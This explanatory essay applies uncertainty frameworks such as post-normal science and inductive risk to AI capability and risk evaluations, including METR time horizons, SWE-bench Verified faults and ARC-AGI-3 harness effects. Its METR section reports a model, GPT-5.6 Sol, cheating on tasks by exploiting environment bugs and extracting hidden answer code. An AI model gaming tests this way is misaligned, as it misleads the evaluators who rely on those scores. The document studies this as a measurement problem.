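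Further studies could close some of these gaps. Righetti proposes such trials about twice a year and wants researchers to start piloting ways to test experts. Progress is slow compared with the technology, since four new frontier models came out during this trial. AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of written plans, with no laboratory work, and says the company's laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

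Other gaps would remain after any number of trials, and they put the question at the epistemological level of uncertainty. The chance of an outbreak depends on who would attempt one, by what route, whether anyone would stop them, and how far the disease would spread. An experimenter can't assign people to become attackers, and there may be routes to harm that no one has thought of.

For now, people bridge the distance with judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The survey asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the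 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made success five times as likely, the median estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasts were also closer together the second time. That could reflect better knowledge, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and people can converge on an account that leaves out something important.

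"Does AI help novices with dangerous biology?" contains at least three questions. The first is whether mid-2025 models raised the completion rate in Hong and colleagues' laboratory, and its uncertainty is mainly technical. The second is whether language models help novices with laboratory work in general, and its uncertainty is methodological. The third is whether they make a deadly outbreak more likely. Its uncertainty is epistemological, and remains so even if either of the first two questions is answered well.

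### Why a narrow interval doesn't show low uncertainty

A confidence interval can greatly understate how uncertain a result is, because it reflects only random variation. Funtowicz and Ravetz quote the statistician J. C. Bailar, who found that random variation was usually small compared with the other uncertainties in the large public problems he had worked on. He wrote that it is "simply swamped by other kinds of uncertainties" in estimates of the health risks of chemicals or the effect of human activity on global temperature. He added that statistical calculation might even make an inference worse.

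The width of a confidence interval depends on how much the data vary and how many there are, given the study's design. It doesn't account for a badly chosen endpoint or an unrepresentative group of people. If Hong and colleagues had recruited a hundred times as many participants and the same proportions had succeeded, the interval around 0.79 would have shrunk to roughly 0.7 to 0.9. That would look like firm proof that AI makes novices less successful, but the result would apply only to those models, to people like those participants, and to a laboratory that somebody else had stocked.

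The Bayesian interval has the same limit, though it covers more. Hong and colleagues say its upper end probably rules out effects greater than 2.62-fold. The "typical" task in that estimate resembles the five they tested. Obtaining materials in secret may not resemble those tasks at all, in which case the interval doesn't apply.

Studies in the same field can each report a narrow uncertainty range and still disagree. *Keep it complex* (2010), by Andy Stirling, who studies scientific advice to governments, describes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none. Results differed by several orders of magnitude across the studies and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study could not have seen this disagreement.

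Funtowicz and Ravetz propose a notation called NUSAP, which attaches information about uncertainty to a number. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, and the last three correspond to technical, methodological and epistemological uncertainty. Spread is the error range, assessment is a judgement of reliability, and pedigree records how the number was produced. Saltelli and colleagues describe scoring pedigree on five-point scales, one of which runs from direct measurements from large samples down to crude speculation.

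The trial's ratio of 0.79 would have a wide spread and a cautious assessment. It would have a good pedigree as a claim about novices in that laboratory, because the researchers assigned people at random and assessed them blind, but a poor one as a claim about the danger of an outbreak. Readers therefore can't rely on the width of an interval to judge whether a question is fairly easy to settle or one that nobody knows how to settle.

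### Stirling's matrix

Stirling offers a rival way to sort uncertainty. He asks how well people know the possible outcomes and, separately, how well they know the likelihoods, which gives four conditions. He calls only one of them "uncertainty", in the sense used by the economist Frank Knight, who kept the word for what nobody can measure. The examples in the table apply the scheme to the laboratory question and are not Stirling's.

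| Condition | Possible outcomes | Likelihoods | Example | What Stirling recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Clear | Known | The completion rate in an exact repeat of the trial | Ordinary statistics |
| Uncertainty | Clear | Unknown | Whether a novice with a newer model could finish a whole project | Separate optimistic and pessimistic cases, each with its assumptions |
| Ambiguity | In dispute | Known well enough | Whether faster progress without completion counts as dangerous help | Show how the answer changes with the way people frame the question |
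| Ignorance | Not all known | Unknown | A route to harm that nobody has considered | Favour reversible, flexible and diverse choices |

The single uncertainty axis doesn't separate ambiguity from other kinds of uncertainty. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. Two people could accept every figure in the trial and still disagree about whether it was alarming, because one cares about finished projects and the other about barriers to getting started. Neither is ignorant of anything relevant, and a better trial wouldn't reconcile them. On Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram, this dispute might count as methodological uncertainty, as ethical uncertainty at the far end of the same axis, or as a conflict of purposes on the vertical axis. Amodio's division into risks, known unknowns and unknown unknowns has no category for it.

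Likelihoods can be known even when the outcomes are in dispute. In the trial, the events are over and the researchers have counted them, so the only remaining dispute is over which of them matter.

Stirling's example of handling ambiguity is a study of genetically modified crops that he and colleagues carried out in 1999. They used multicriteria mapping, in which each adviser scores the options and weights the criteria, so readers can see how different views of the problem lead to different rankings. Civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, saw the value of having the alternatives laid out.

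The matrix is more useful when experts accept the same figures but still disagree about the answer, or when an assessor has to choose what form advice should take. It also discourages people from forcing a probability onto a question that can't support one. It is less useful for checking a particular number, because it has no separate place for doubts about whether a study's method was reliable. An assessor who filed the novice trial under "risk" could still miss the coding problem that Rodriguez and colleagues found, which is the kind of problem the methodological test is meant to catch.

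## How to judge what is at stake in a question

### Size and conflict

Funtowicz and Ravetz write that the decision stakes in applied science are "simple as well as small". Stakes are small when nobody could lose much, and simple when everyone wants the same thing from the decision. The vertical axis combines these two properties, although stakes can have one without the other.

Calling the stakes of a question "high" can hide whether people have conflicting purposes or could lose a lot. Two neighbours arguing about the height of a hedge have conflicting purposes, though neither could lose much. They need a fair way to settle their dispute, and more research on hedges won't give them one. An asteroid heading for Earth would threaten everybody, and nearly everybody would want to stop it, so they would need calculations they could trust.

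Large losses tend to create conflict, often over how to prevent them. If an attempt to deflect an asteroid might fall short and move the impact from one country to another, the two governments would soon disagree about whether to try.

An assessor should record the size of the stakes separately from the conflict over them. On one reading of the 1993 definitions, conflict takes a question to the top of the axis. Under that reading, a large loss that everyone wants to avoid rules out applied science, which requires small stakes, but professional consultancy might still be enough if experts can manage the uncertainty. The chapter in von Schomberg's collection ranks problems by size, so it would put a threat to civilisation in the outer zone even if nobody disagreed about it.

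### What a mistake would cost

A test can indicate an effect that isn't there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Funtowicz and Ravetz use the consequences of such errors to show how the two axes are connected. In applied science, researchers rely on standard statistical methods and set the error rates at conventional values "without reflection". Under the most common convention, when there is no effect, a test will still indicate one about one time in twenty.

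A mistake can end a professional's career, so consultants have to treat possible errors as risks and use judgement, even if they also calculate. If a case goes to court, they must also consider which side has the burden of proof. Funtowicz and Ravetz say that where this burden falls reflects a society's values, because it depends on whom people think it more important to protect from harm.

Funtowicz and Ravetz's account of the harm done by different errors stops at consultancy. It extends naturally to the outer zone, where the parties disagree about how much harm each error does. A factory owner and the people living downstream, for example, disagree about which error is worse, and an expert has no single client whose priorities can settle the disagreement.

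Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no scientist can avoid such choices. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wasn't sure they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

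Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that scientists take this risk throughout a study, including when they choose a method and classify the data. Her main example is an experiment in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts couldn't agree, so they took a majority vote.

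If a pathologist counts every borderline growth as harmless, dioxin will look safer, and the public will suffer if that's wrong. Counting them all as cancer could lead to unnecessary regulation, which industry would have to pay for. The 1990 count led the state of Maine to relax its rules.

The experiment also left open whether there is a dose below which dioxin doesn't cause cancer. It used only 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect an effect in one rat in a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

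Douglas doesn't think values can count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. She thinks values affect only how much evidence is enough and which way to lean when the evidence is ambiguous. If she is right, the preset error rates of applied science also contain a value judgement, which somebody made earlier. The inner zone differs from the others because nobody has a good reason to reopen that judgement.

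### When a precaution is worth taking

A simple model from weather forecasting makes Rudner's principle exact. Let *p* be the probability of a loss, *L* the loss that a precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take it pays *L* if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, which averages *p* × *L*. The precaution is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, so the rule is to take it when

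*p* > *C*/*L*.

If a safeguard would prevent only half of the damage, only that half counts towards *L*, and the threshold doubles.

The threshold depends on the user. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites studies that put the ratio at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A 10% chance of damaging weather would therefore justify protecting the orchard but not gritting the road.

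The rule assumes that people can express every loss as a number and that they care only about their average expense over many decisions. Neither assumption fits well when people can decide only once, or when the losses are ones such as deaths. Even then, the rule can help show what people disagree about.

A forecaster who says only "frost" or "no frost" has in effect decided for everyone how likely frost must be before they act. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, prefer to give people the probability and let them decide what to do. In a well-known objection to Rudner, critics propose that all scientists do the same. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and could be wrong about that too.

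His reply is more convincing for weather forecasts than for unprecedented disasters. Forecasters make thousands of predictions, and anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days when they gave a 10% chance. Nobody can check a single probability for an unprecedented disaster this way, so users can't easily tell how the choices behind the number affected it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

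### An invented dispute

In this example, with invented figures, two parties are considering the same safeguard against the same accident. For the first party, the safeguard costs 1 and the accident would cost 1,000, so its threshold is 0.1%. For the second, the safeguard costs 20 and the accident would cost 100, so its threshold is 20%. The best estimate of the accident's probability is 1%, with a range from 0.2% to 5%.

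| Probability of the accident | First party's average loss without the safeguard, which costs it 1 | Second party's average loss without the safeguard, which costs it 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 5 |

The first party wants the safeguard at every probability in the range, and the second wants it at none of them, so a more precise estimate within the range can't settle their disagreement. They would agree only if the probability turned out to be below 0.1% or above 20%, which would mean the range was wrong.

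If the two parties' thresholds for adopting the safeguard were 0.8% and 1.2%, research could settle their disagreement. Both would adopt the safeguard if an improved estimate were 3%, and both would do without it if the estimate were 0.4%. They would still disagree if the estimate stayed between 0.8% and 1.2%.

To tell a conflict of purposes from a shortage of facts, an assessor can ask each party how probable the loss would have to be before they changed their mind. If the whole range of plausible probabilities lies between their answers, they disagree because of what they stand to lose and what they value. Parties may exaggerate their answers, so the assessor should also look at what risks they accept in similar cases.

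The example also shows why size and conflict are different. Multiplying every figure by a million makes a wrong decision far worse but leaves both thresholds unchanged. Much more research is then worth paying for if the thresholds are close together, but if they are 0.1% and 20%, that research still wouldn't persuade either side.

The parties might be able to bargain even if they never agree. Together they would pay 21 for the safeguard and lose 1,100 in the accident, so their joint threshold is about 1.9%. At a probability of 5%, the first party could pay the second 30 to accept the safeguard, and both would be better off. At 1%, no payment would do that. The joint threshold lies inside the range, so measurement would matter again if the parties could bargain. Often they can't, because the people at risk are too poor or too numerous, or haven't been born yet. Others may refuse to put a price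 on their safety.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, the burden of proof determines what people do by default and who must produce the evidence to change it. In Funtowicz and Ravetz's example of pollution, officials can treat a process as safe until someone proves it dangerous, or as dangerous until someone proves it safe. The choice often depends on which error people fear more. Orwat and colleagues point out that doctors usually try harder to avoid missing an illness, while criminal courts try harder to avoid convicting an innocent person. They argue that choosing error rates for an AI system is a value judgement of the same kind.

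*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two positions on who has the burden of proof for AI models. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as many high-risk industries do. Righetti also argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes, and so shows the capability, isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. If policymakers have to prove danger, a pass isn't enough to stop a release. If developers have to show safety, a pass could stop the release until they explain why the capability isn't dangerous in practice.

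A related problem is how to interpret a safety test that finds nothing wrong. When a red team tries to provoke harmful behaviour from a model and fails, the failure may be weak or strong evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that developers can calculate how much a clean result would show before they run the test. One of its examples is a test of 520 prompts, each treated as an independent trial. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has only about a 0.5% chance of giving none during the test, but a model that does so for one prompt in a thousand has about a 59% chance. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate but weak evidence against the lower one. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the rarer failures would do.

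OpenAI has sometimes taken on the burden of proof itself. Its Preparedness Framework requires stricter safeguards for models rated as having more dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, as a precaution, the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical risks. In February 2026 it took the same precaution for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

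Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a model can get the stricter safeguards even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous. This makes sense if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm from the attacks they might prevent. But people can rarely rule anything out completely, so somebody still has to decide which doubts are serious enough. In these cases OpenAI decided, so it kept much of the judgement even though it had accepted the burden of proof.

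False alarms can also do harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might argue, with evidence, that its safeguards make a model safe enough. It warns that evaluations with overly conservative assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

Roulston and Smith worked out when the boy in Aesop's fable should cry wolf. Each response costs the villagers $60 in lost work, and a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep, so he should shout when the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might then be false. If the villagers stop responding after too many false alarms, he should wait until he is more confident. In one simple version of the model, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.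 False alarms should raise the threshold less for a rating that automatically triggers safeguards, because people can't simply ignore it.

### A low bar for grave risks

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI "doomsday" as a distraction from present harms. He argues that the editors would have needed great confidence, and far more expertise, to set aside the possibility that AI threatens human survival, though he doesn't claim to show that it does.

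He suggests commercial aviation as a standard. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is crude because it's unclear what would count as one "flight" for a technology that people develop over decades.

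One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI disaster. Price replies that risk managers often have to work with contested expert estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to support their warning either.

Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, someone could block almost anything by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The same problem appears in the formula, because *C*/*L* approaches zero as *L* grows. Price answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. This may answer the objection for AI, but not in general. It also shifts the argument to which experts to believe, and Price acknowledges that major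 figures disagree.

A better answer considers the cost of the precaution. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a disaster would cost 1,000,000. An inquiry that costs 10 and leads to the disaster being prevented is worthwhile if the disaster's probability is above 0.001%. Halting an industry at a cost of 50,000 would require a probability above 5%. A grave risk therefore deserves attention on very little evidence, but an expensive response needs more. The argument Price makes is mainly a call for attention, and as that it is convincing. It does less to settle the dispute over slowing AI development, because that precaution could be very expensive.

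### Whether every technical question inherits the stakes

Suppose a developer uses a test to help decide whether to release a model, and a bad decision could hurt millions of people. If we give the test the same stakes as the decision, it can't be applied science, which requires low stakes. The same argument would apply to all other questions in AI safety, since researchers study them to inform decisions like this one.

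Inductive risk gives this argument some support. A mistake in the method or the data can affect the decision, and definitions may affect it too. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of artificial general intelligence can have large social effects, and that social and political values should therefore influence which definition people accept.

If work always had the same stakes as the decisions it informs, almost nothing in any field would count as applied science, because the results of applied science always serve some larger purpose. For example, a chemist may calibrate an instrument that a laboratory uses to measure pollution, and a government may use the measurements to decide whether to close a factory. If the calibration had the same stakes as that decision, it would count as post-normal science too.

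The nesting rule avoids this result, because calibration stays routine inside the larger problem. Funtowicz and Ravetz say the whole activity is "reinterpreted" in the wider setting, so the routine work isn't completely separate from the dispute. The rule doesn't determine how much of the larger problem's stakes apply to a particular technical question.

Douglas says there is little point in weighing the consequences of error when there is almost no chance of one, and no need to when an error would affect nothing outside the field, as in research on the coherence of atom beams. When the consequences are hard to foresee, she would decide case by case. AI safety research usually has consequences outside the field, but some of its questions leave very little room for error. For example, if two people counting a model's correct answers are sure to get the same total, it hardly matters how much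 depends on the count.

The threshold rule also limits what is at stake. In the invented dispute, a study might raise the estimate from 1% to 2%. If the thresholds were 0.1% and 20%, nobody would change their decision, so an error in the study would do little harm. If they were 0.8% and 1.2%, the second party would adopt the safeguard, so an error could lead to the wrong decision.

Together these limits suggest that a question takes on the stakes of a decision to the extent that a plausible error in the answer would change that decision. I infer this rule from Douglas and the cost-loss model; Funtowicz and Ravetz do not propose it. Under this rule, the question of what a model scores on an agreed test takes on little of the release decision's stakes, because there is hardly any room for error once everyone has accepted the scoring method. There is a great deal of room for error in judging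 whether the score shows that the model is safe enough to release, so that question takes on the full stakes of the release.

So some AI safety questions can be applied science. But choosing the test or setting the pass mark has higher stakes than counting the answers. It helps if the parties agree on the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the result.

### Secrecy as a source of stakes

The stakes can also rise when a company keeps a result private, as in the hiring example. Funtowicz and Ravetz call such privately owned results "corporate know-how", and a dispute over access to them can move even a simple question out of the applied science region of the diagram.

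Orwat and colleagues observe that private providers hold much of the knowledge about the risks of AI systems, which makes it hard for others to replicate or refute the providers' findings. They also point out that a system can be opaque because the law protects its software as a trade secret or because the provider hasn't put enough effort into making it understandable, as well as because it is technically complex. Anyone who wants to know how a system reaches its decisions may therefore be in conflict with a company that wants to protect its business.

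Secrecy can also make a question more uncertain for outsiders. A developer may know that its staff scored a test correctly, but an outsider who can't see the prompts or the scoring has to allow for errors that the developer has already ruled out. For the outsider, more of the plausible errors could change the decision, so more of what is at stake in that decision depends on the answer to the question.

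Unlike a conflict over thresholds, this problem may go away if the company publishes the details. Publishing isn't always sensible, because some results would help an attacker, and a developer could train its next model on published test questions. An independent auditor could check the work in confidence instead, but the public would have to trust the auditor, and the parties might disagree about who should choose the auditor.

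## Where questions about AI capability fall

The placements here are inferences from Funtowicz and Ravetz's definitions. The question of what a model scores on a fixed set of tasks belongs to applied science. The questions of how long a task a frontier model can complete and when AI will do AI research without people belong to professional consultancy and post-normal science, respectively.

### A score on a fixed task set

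Benchmark scores meet most of the requirements of applied science. The tasks stay the same, anyone with access can run them again, and a computer usually marks the answers. Repeated runs show how much of the difference between two models is due to chance, so the uncertainty is technical. The stakes are also low, because a buyer who picks the slightly worse of two models can switch later. Two cases from 2026 cast doubt on this placement.

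ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the organisation behind the test, ARC Prize, ran OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

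| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

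ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things, which makes the 37-point gap between their scores less alarming. The Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, and the adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. A buyer who plans to use OpenAI's own software should look at the adapter score, and one comparing several companies' models should look at the Standard score. Choosing between them takes a little judgement about the buyer's purpose, but it doesn't require disputing either figure.

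Questions about AI capability can produce misleading comparisons when they leave out the harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but smaller than the one reported.

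ARC Prize gives no error range for these scores, and readers seem to need one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be a real effect or partly luck. Repeated runs would show which, so the uncertainty is technical.

### When the tests are wrong

Faulty tasks threaten the placement more than harnesses do, because a tester can count successes on them correctly and still not measure the intended capability. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests it can't see.

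*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

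The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If no correct solution could pass those 82, the highest score a model could earn fairly would be 83.6%. The best reported score had reached 80.9%, so a buyer could learn very little from small differences between the leading models. OpenAI chose problems that a model had often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct code but a poor way to find tests that accept bad code.

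Most of these faults are technical errors that can be repaired. Once someone has pointed out the hidden function name, nobody would defend the test, and a programmer can rewrite it. It is harder to know how many faults remain. These ones remained after a 2024 review in which OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 candidate problems for this kind of fault. OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and NeuronFeed reports that the company later found breaking faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. Deciding whether a vague description permits a particular solution evidently takes judgement, and a panel of competent reviewers can miss many faults.

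OpenAI's other finding is harder to correct for. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which means they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, which it recalled from the software's release notes. Rerunning the test can't remove what a model has already learned. The score stays exact and repeatable but becomes a poor guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar bug. This doubt is methodological because it concerns whether the test suits its purpose.

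Question 1 therefore stays in applied science as long as it concerns only the score. A buyer who wants to predict performance on new work needs more than the score, and how much more depends on how closely that work resembles the test. At a minimum, the score should be reported with the model version, harness, effort setting, number of runs and spread between runs. Someone should also audit a sample of the passes as well as the failures, and keep some tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

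### How METR fits a time horizon

A percentage score doesn't show how difficult the tasks were. METR's time horizon is meant to show this by measuring difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. It is not how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

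METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable human times it uses estimates. A model then makes several attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

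*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, which is roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The formula then gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. The 80% time horizon is about an hour and ten minutes. The same model can therefore be described as able to do twelve-hour tasks or one-hour tasks, depending on the standard of reliability.

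### One model, three answers

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. By cheating METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

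| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model did the same things in every row, so the estimate grows at least 24-fold only because METR changes what it counts as a success. Running Sol another thousand times would narrow the intervals, but the estimates would still differ. Two of the three estimates lie outside the interval for METR's standard method because that interval doesn't include uncertainty about the scoring rule. This is methodological uncertainty by the tests for the horizontal axis.

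An employer who wants the work done properly should count cheating as failure, as METR normally does. But this rule may underestimate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding attempts that involved cheating avoids this problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes is the hardest rule to defend as a measure of engineering skill, though it may interest someone who wants to know what a system can achieve by any means.

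METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. This is very much how a consultant works, and OpenAI was the client. OpenAI had to review and approve the post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

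### The shortage of long tasks

Even if no model had cheated, METR had few tasks that could show where the strongest models stop succeeding. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, yet the estimates for Sol were 71 and 270 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

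With so little data on long tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects on the estimate. In March METR (2026) showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. Without the public tasks, the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which the model did very well. METR also altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This *lowered* the estimate to 9 hours, because the fitted curve fell more steeply without the occasional careless failures on easy tasks. METR had also just corrected a technical error in its fitting method that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. There was an agreed remedy for that error, but there is no agreed way to choose the curve.

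The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. This seems too strong. The tasks range over a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so errors of a few hours hardly affect the finding that horizons have grown enormously. Witkin's objection is much stronger against reading "12 hours" as a guarantee about ordinary office work. In a 2026 METR post on the measure's limitations, a co-author of the original paper says that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

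Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR has begun to add them. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That account is third-hand, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

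The update also included tasks that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer suite of checkable tasks will reduce the technical uncertainty, but somebody still has to judge how far success on those tasks carries over to work that a computer can't mark.

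### Placing the length of task

For an employer deciding how much work to hand over, the stakes are moderate, as they are for a consultant's client. A failed project wastes money and time, and the employer bears most of the loss. The choice among the three estimates for Sol doesn't always affect this decision. On a two-hour task, success is more likely than failure under all three. On a 24-hour task, failure is more likely under METR's standard estimate, but success is more likely under the other two.

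Question 2 falls in professional consultancy on both axes. A sensible employer would ask for the horizon under each scoring rule and at the reliability the job requires, then try the model on a sample of the company's own work and get a second opinion. Some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon, which it says would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length.

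The same number is also used where the stakes are higher. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and AI companies competing for the longest horizon. A developer that wants to impress investors would use a high score differently from a regulator that wants an early warning. The employer's question stays in the middle zone, but the question of whether the chart justifies a national investment programme would fall outside it.

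### When AI will do AI research without people

Forecasters who seem to disagree about the date of question 3 are often forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder", a system able to take over an AI company's programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel considered artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming the technology arrives before 2100.

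Both forecasts could be right, since a system might write all of a laboratory's code decades before it surpassed leading lawyers and accountants. Neither event is quite the one in question 3, because research also involves deciding what to study and judging whether a result means anything. Answering the question requires an agreed sign that people are no longer necessary, such as a new model that AI systems designed and trained without a person choosing the experiments.

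Specifying the event wouldn't produce a firm date. The METR author points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures model can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. That parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less time than the one before, and there is little data on it.

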